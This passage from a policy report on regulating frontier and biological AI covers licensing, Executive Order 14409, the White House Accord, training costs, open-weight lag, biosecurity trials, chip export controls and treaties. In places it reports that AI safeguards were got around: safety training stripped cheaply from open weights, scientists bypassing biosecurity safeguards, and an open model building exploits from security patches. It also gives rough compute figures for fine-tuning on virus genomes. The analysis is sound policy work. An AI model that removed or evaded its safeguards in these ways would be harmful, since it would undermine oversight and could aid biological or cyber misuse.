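Walsh and Gronvall concluded that officials should work out how to assess risks and benefits before choosing specific interventions. That was sensible advice in 2024. Since then, the capability list from Pannu and colleagues and the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels have made the categories much more precise, so vagueness is now a weaker reason to wait.

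### Licences and large companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Licensing is an obvious way to do this, because it keeps out competitors who can't get a licence. An application that costs $10 million would use 0.05% of a company's $20 billion revenue but half of the $20 million a start-up has raised. When Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful models, critics suspected him of trying to protect OpenAI from new competitors.

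The large companies have not always acted as if regulation would help them, though. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Legislators can also put the heaviest duties on the largest firms, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. That answers the objection for safety plans and audits, but it doesn't fully answer it for licensing, because a newcomer training its first frontier model might have no revenue and would still need approval.

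The government has favoured particular companies even without a licensing law. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reported that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, under unpublished criteria. She expects that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access. Altman made a similar complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6, saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). With a published licensing standard, a small company would at least know what it had to do.

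### The fear of losing the lead

The Trump administration's main argument is about competition. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration has also opposed international rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of the US delegation spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

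Opponents of binding controls argue that a rule in only one country does more harm than good. If American developers have to wait for permission and Chinese developers don't, Chinese models improve while American ones sit unused. Customers switch to models that American officials can't inspect, and dangerous models exist anyway.

The argument that binding controls would let foreign developers catch up is more convincing when a rule slows domestic developers down a lot. Publishing a safety plan or admitting an auditor once a year need not delay a launch. The argument is strong against a licence that takes a year to obtain, because a company could lose its lead while it waits. Its strength also depends on whether foreign developers have the chips to catch up and what their own governments demand of them.

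The argument tends to be self-fulfilling, because each government that refuses to bind its developers gives the others a reason to refuse too. The administration has also applied it inconsistently, since its order against Anthropic placed no comparable burden on the company's foreign competitors.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration instead asks companies to cooperate. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not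 authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Because the tests concern cyber capabilities, a model that could design a biological virus but couldn't hack a bank would not qualify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has separate voluntary agreements with developers that cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review.

Officials finished the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Keeping the tests secret may be justified, since attackers could learn from a published test what to look for. Hiding the participants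 and deadlines is harder to justify, and outsiders can't judge whether the reviews accomplish anything.

A company faces no penalty under the order for declining to join or for withdrawing later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stay out.

Refusing a review may be risky. The order leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department invoked export law against Anthropic. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies, according to Mondaq (2026). It isn't clear that declining a review would count. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they expect resistance to leave them worse off.

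### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

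The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least until the signatories agree on standards, largely decide what the auditor looks for. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the results.

The government has since added some dates. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by that date. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois starts to require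 audits. Speed is an advantage of voluntary agreements, as it is of funding conditions.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), but a company that withdrew would face no legal penalty for doing so. It would attract bad publicity and perhaps some official displeasure, and it would still have to obey state and European law. A company that left openly would have made no false claim, so it would probably run less legal risk than one that stayed in and lied about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about AI safety, according to the National Law Review.

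In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and their record since then suggests what to expect from similar promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on public evidence of their compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores could be too low because companies may do more than they disclose, particularly about security, but without an inspector the public can judge them only by their disclosures.

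The accord could also favor incumbents. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the largest developers may end up writing rules that smaller ones feel obliged to follow. Crowell & Moring note that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Even the administration may not rely on voluntary promises for long. On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The recommendations are due in early February 2027. According to the accord, "it may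 make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Of the five developers, only the frontier company takes part in these arrangements. The foreign company did not sign the accord, and neither the accord nor the executive order covers the university group, the small biology company or the individual at home. Opponents of binding controls would see that as an advantage, since most small developers are harmless and can get on with their work. But if one of them built a dangerous model, no reviewer or auditor under either arrangement would be checking for it. The case for leaving small developers alone therefore depends on how hard it still is to build such a model.

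## How low the barriers to building a dangerous model are

A government can regulate a few large companies fairly easily, but it has no clear target if anyone with a laptop can build a dangerous model. People who argue about "barriers to entry" often mean different barriers, with very different costs. A frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a small biological AI model can cost less than a new car to train. Removing the safeguards from a published model can cost only a few dollars. Turning a design into something that infects people also takes laboratory skill, which is harder to price.

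### Training a frontier model

Computing power is the easiest cost to estimate. By the earlier figure, an H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in training. DeepSeek reported that its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per hour for a similar chip. At that rent and the H100's speed, the model's operation count gives a cost of $4.6 million, so the method is good enough for a rough comparison.

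The table applies it to five other models. The operation counts for the first three come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Those for the two Evo models come from the earlier rule of thumb.

| Model | Kind | Training operations | Chip rental at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | Closed, general-purpose | 5 × 10²⁶ | About $700 million |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general-purpose | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About $90 million |
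| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight, general-purpose | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About $8 million |
| Evo 2 | Open-weight, biological | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | About $3 million |
| Evo (first version) | Open-weight, biological | 1.3 × 10²² | About $18,000 |

Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Renting chips is also only part of the cost. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments, and a newcomer would have to pay for similar work as well as for staff and data.

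Using more computation doesn't guarantee a better model. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a single number that combines many tests. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 about six months earlier with perhaps 86 times as much computation. The margins of error overlap widely, so it is safest to treat the two models as equal.

A firm near the frontier can also be fairly small by the standards of the industry. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public that January, but its revenue was low. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which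 California's heaviest duties begin.

These costs strengthen the case for using statutory duties and licensing to govern whoever reaches a new capability first, because few organisations can pay for the largest training runs. The case is weaker for later developers, because a company that reaches the same capability half a year later may need so little computation that it falls below every threshold in force.

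### Training a biological AI model

University scientists can afford to train models that design DNA. The first Evo model had about 7 billion parameters and learned from roughly 300 billion letters of DNA. Training it took $18,000 of chip time, far less than its developers' salaries would have cost. Its training compute would have been below even the special threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked executive order on AI. Evo 2 cost $3 million to train, which is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded company.

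Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through 15,000 virus genomes of about 5,000 letters each takes some 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on one H100, which is too small a job for any cloud provider to notice.

Scientists used Evo to make 16 working bacterial viruses, or phages, which is still the most striking result from models of this kind. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that they used both generations of the model, and that a relatively lightweight model can do such work if it is fine-tuned on good genomic data.

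The experiment shows that a model can write a complete genome that works, and that an academic group can afford the computing. It doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people. The phage the team started from has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, and biologists have studied it for decades. Even among the designs the scientists chose to build, about 94% failed. They could test the designs safely because the viruses attack only bacteria, a convenience that someone designing a human virus would not have.

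The team also consisted of specialists. On a RAND (2026) podcast, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguished AI that lowers the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon from AI that designs something not found in nature. The phage genomes are evidence about new designs, but they provide little evidence of what an untrained person could do, at least until an AI agent can run the specialised software for them.

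The low cost of building biological models strengthens the case for research review backed by grant conditions, since most developers of these models are academics. It also strengthens the case for controlling new pathogen data, which is much harder to get than $18,000 of chip time. It counts against any rule that depends on identifying developers by their large training runs.

### Running and altering a published model

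Cheap imitation did not erase the big companies' lead as quickly as seemed possible in 2023. A Stanford group spent less than $600 on Alpaca, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) showed that models of this kind picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its ability. Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

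Open-weight models now lag closed ones by much less than before. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Later that year, *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its research, added an estimate for cyber capabilities alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, also covers only cyber tasks.

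| Source | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall, for GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so a gap of a month or two between these estimates means little. AISI's figure was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, but the lag could widen again. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and the institute does not assume that open models will repeat them. The British and American institutes later tested the open-weight Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models on cyberattacks, The Decoder reported.

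Developers' claims tend to make the lag look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and biology is where such conclusions would be most useful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) offers a small hint. A researcher asked several models one harmless technical question about preparing clinical samples, and an expert colleague graded the answers. Two open-weight models each scored 85%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. With only one question and one grader, the test shows little more than that a cheap open model can sometimes match an expensive closed one.

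Open models also refuse less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Anyone who has the weights can remove the remaining refusals. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov described stripping the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model in half an hour on one chip, which would cost about a dollar to rent. This lets a user access whatever biological information the model already contains, though it doesn't add any new information.

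A home computer can't easily run the largest open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 118 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the largest gaming cards hold 32. But Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year. Anyone who doesn't want to wait can rent a server or pay for an online service. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

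For cyberattacks, obtaining a dangerous model may be the last barrier, because the attacker doesn't need a laboratory. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded against six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### What four months gives a regulator

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, officials can expect an open-weight model to have it some months later, without reliable safeguards. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare.

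An agency that already has the power to act can do so within four months. NIH suspended gain-of-function funding in about six weeks, and the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic three days after the release of Fable 5. But four months is far too short to pass a law, or even to put the DNA screening policy into effect, which takes 340 days. A regulator that wants to use the four-month lag therefore needs its powers and testing programme in place beforehand. Software companies could then fix weaknesses, and DNA suppliers could update their screening, before the open model was released.

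The lag also depends on a few publishers. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service, although it had published the weights of several earlier models. If a few more companies did the same, the lag would grow even without a new rule. A duty on those who publish the weights of strong general-purpose models would therefore apply to few organisations, even though millions of people can download the weights. However, many of those organisations are Chinese.

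Opponents of binding controls can also cite the short lag between restricted and open models. If an open model will match a restricted one within a few months, a licence that delays the restricted one protects the public only for those months. This argument is strongest against rules that cover only closed models, and weaker against a rule on open release, which would itself lengthen the lag.

### Turning a design into a physical agent

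A would-be attacker with a good model still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Active Site trial mentioned earlier, tested how much AI helps with that work.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

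Completion rates were 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, which worked without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Because so few participants succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

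The results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence that these models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but the models may still have helped.

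The real barrier could be higher or lower than the trial suggests. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or carry one product through from start to finish. But an attacker could take more than eight weeks, and could study at home, which the trial's rules forbade. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a biology graduate.

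### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Virologists often say that the real obstacle is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Scientists also have to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

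Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need nothing more. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse, and their argument rests largely on their own laboratory experience.

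The trial partly supports them. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on touch and visual judgement, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, which begins with a planning problem they could have solved at a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines that planning problem using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had requested the right pieces of DNA. But many had also ordered wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

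If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because people who find the right plan also tend to be more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice seems to explain much of the failure, and AI companies can fix it faster than novices can improve their lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

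### Why models do so well on paper

Models overtook most specialists on written tests some time ago. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models beat its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%.

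Such tests show that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice can extract it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

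The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score unaided. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People may learn to use the models better, and an AI agent that plans the work itself would need less from its user. Automated laboratories, which the Congressional Research Service says can run experiments with little or no human participation, could also lower the barrier posed by hands-on laboratory work.

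Safeguards on closed models did not stop many of the novices in Zhang's study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. The Congressional Research Service also notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its biosecurity safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

These results give opponents of binding controls a reasonable argument about the models of 2025, which had little measurable effect on laboratory work. They also support controls on DNA and other materials, since every participant in the laboratory trial received materials that an attacker would have to obtain. The written tests give more support to duties on frontier companies, whose models contain the knowledge and keep improving. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that signatories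 of the June open letter on DNA screening, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called it "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode. The laboratory trial can't rule this out, because it tested the models of 2025.

### What measurement would settle it

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help most. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. Newer written and computer-based tests only partly fill the gap. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, but that recent models have gained most on difficult questions that may matter for real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret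 raw laboratory data. These tasks are closer to real work, but they don't require a novice to carry out the model's advice.

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times the size of the groups in 2025. Tracking each step would reduce the number somewhat. Adding biology graduates would show whether AI helps people who already have basic skills, and adding a group with an open-weight model would show what a person could do once no company can cut off access.

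Lack of money need not prevent testing of these barriers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA*. Such a body could also measure how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models in biology, as AISI has done for cyberattacks. For specialised biological models, it could give a small team a fixed budget and a harmless virus, and measure how much of a missing ability the team can restore by fine-tuning.

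Timing is harder to fix. The 2025 trial ended on 22 August, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months, one as capable as the models in the trial could be available for download before anyone had read the results. To act in time, officials would have to start such a trial before the closed model's release or see the interim results.

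## Whether rules can reach developers in other countries

A rule that binds only American developers leaves out a large part of the risk, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed models by only a few months. Inspectors can visit an American AI company's offices, and a court can freeze its bank accounts. A company in Hangzhou may have no offices or bank accounts in the United States, yet Americans can download its model within minutes of its release.

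### Why enforcement usually stops at the border

A government can write a law about what people do abroad, but that doesn't entitle it to enforce the law there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. If Congress banned a certain kind of training run worldwide, American agents would still need Malaysia's consent to search a data centre there.

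Governments help one another enforce their laws, but only within limits. Extradition usually requires that both countries treat the conduct as a crime, and hardly any country makes it a crime to publish a model. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a California penalty has little effect on a foreign company without American assets.

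A government can reach a developer in another country by making compliance a condition of doing business in its market, controlling something the developer needs, or persuading the other government to adopt the rule. NIH has used the second method by cutting off research grants to some foreign laboratories, but few AI companies depend on American grants.

### Conditions on market access

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before doing so. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers questions from the Commission's AI Office, and must resign and inform the office if the provider seems to be breaking the law. The Commission therefore has somebody in Europe to question, though the provider is still liable for any fines.

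Putting a model's weights online can bring its provider under the EU AI Act. The Act treats a model as on the market if the provider supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give uploading to a public repository as an example. Providers of free open-weight models don't need a representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. On paper, a Chinese company that uploads a model with systemic risk has the same duties as OpenAI to test it and report incidents.

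If the company ignores those duties, the Commission can fine it and ask it to withdraw the model, but can't seize money held outside Europe. So in the formula p × S > G, S is at most what the company would lose by leaving the European market. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million. If it has no European assets and earns €5 million a year there, it would take twelve years for the earnings lost by leaving to equal the fine. A company that gives its model away and sells nothing in Europe would lose almost nothing by leaving.

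European privacy regulators have already tried to enforce their rules on foreign AI companies. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview replied that it did no business in the EU, and by late 2025 it had apparently paid none of the fines. In January 2025 the Italian regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its model weights.

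A regulator can often achieve more by putting duties on intermediaries, such as app stores, cloud companies, sites that host models and local firms that build products on them. Apple and Google, which run app stores, have plenty to lose in Italy even if DeepSeek doesn't. The European Commission's guidelines take this approach to some extent. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the provider's duties. Tencent has published several models under licences that exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Such a clause may protect Tencent from regulators, but it doesn't stop people in those places from downloading the models.

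Market access works better for DNA, because the supplier has to deliver a physical product that customs officers can stop. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would cover foreign providers that sell to American customers, and Hopkins suggests that such requirements could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty. The requirements would not affect a foreign supplier that sells only in its own country.

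### Control of chips

The United States claims authority over advanced chips wherever they are, because their makers use American technology. A Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It is meant to stop developers from getting around chip controls by renting remote access through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, a practice The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

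The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides computing power above a threshold to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the maximum power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Separately, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports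 the shipments.

Foreign data centre operators have duties too, even if they had no part in importing the chips. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. That threat could persuade an operator in Johor to comply even if it has never sold anything to an American, because it will want the next generation of chips. The department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

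The threshold is low for a frontier model but not for a biological one. By the earlier estimate, 750 H100s running for 90 days complete 750 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Evo 2's training required. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips would take more than ten years. So a Chinese company could train a model like Evo 2 on rented chips without crossing the threshold, provided the data centre had no other such customers.

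The rule doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't stop an Indian company from training models at home for customers outside the restricted countries. It also can't stop China from making its own chips, and each refusal to export chips gives Chinese companies another reason to try. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

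Chip controls also don't set rules for how foreign developers behave. The new rule restricts computing power by where a company is headquartered, so it treats a Chinese laboratory that tests its models carefully the same as one that doesn't. Officials will review licence applications case by case, so they could in principle require biological testing in return for chips. But a company has little reason to accept that condition if it expects to lose access anyway under the next administration or in the next trade dispute.

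If the rule is challenged, a court may strike down at least part of it. As with the Fable 5 order, the department is claiming a power over remote access that Congress has not clearly given it, and WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department has authority for every part of the rule. The department also repealed President Biden's export control on model weights, which nobody had enforced and which had exempted published weights.

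### Treaties with and without inspectors

A treaty could bind the governments that foreign developers have to obey. One precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose nearly 190 parties promise never to develop or stockpile biological agents without a peaceful justification. The convention binds states and leaves each to pass laws for its own companies and scientists.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a weak model for international AI rules because it has no system for checking whether its parties comply. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down the inquiry Russia proposed. Governments negotiated a system of inspections in the 1990s, but the United States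 rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

That argument had some merit, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. A treaty that banned AI "for biological weapons" would be at least as hard to check, because a data centre training a drug-design model looks much like one training a weapon-design model. According to Zhang, the convention's parties set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

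Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them. The threshold for many weapons ingredients is one tonne a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants, take samples and compare their findings with the records. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, totalling about 72,000 tonnes.

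Chemical weapons inspectors have had less success with chemicals that governments don't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any party to the convention can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none seems to have done so.

Advanced chips resemble listed chemicals in that few companies make them and officials can count them. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an inspection system that relies on both facts. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained it, and governments would track chips from the factory. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the chips.

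Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If the records are reliable, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run needs only 150 chips, the chance falls to 36%. The calculation leaves out undeclared chips, which a cheating government would probably prefer to use. Like most controls on computing power, inspections would work better for an agreement about very large models than for one about small biological models.

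No government has agreed to anything like this. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not provide for inspections of data centres. The Centre for Future Generations points out that existing arms control bodies may lack the expertise to test AI models. If a model were good at designing nerve agents, it isn't clear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first.

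### Dual-use rules outside the United States

Many countries already oversee some dangerous research, and several bind private laboratories more tightly than the United States does.

| Jurisdiction | Research oversight | DNA synthesis screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Binding: laboratories must notify the authorities of listed pathogens and of work with genetically modified organisms. Grant conditions: funders' policies on misuse | Voluntary guidance, published in 2024 |
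| European Union | Binding: export controls, and rules on modified microorganisms that member states put into national law. Grant conditions: ethics checks for misuse | The Commission proposed a binding duty in December 2025 |
| China | Binding: the 2021 Biosecurity Law requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research | No mandatory national system; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
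| New Zealand | Binding: researchers need approval to create genetically modified organisms | An initiative is under way, according to Hopkins |

The British, European and New Zealand rules on modified organisms apply regardless of who funds the work. They mainly address safety, so a reviewer might not ask how someone could misuse the results, but they show that a government can require private laboratories to seek review. Like the American rules, they cover work with particular organisms and hardly affect research done entirely on a computer.

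Zhang finds that dual-use governance is fragmented worldwide, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, and names Denmark and Uganda among the countries that have taken their own steps. A supplier or laboratory looking for lenient rules would have many countries to choose from.

### China's rules for its own developers

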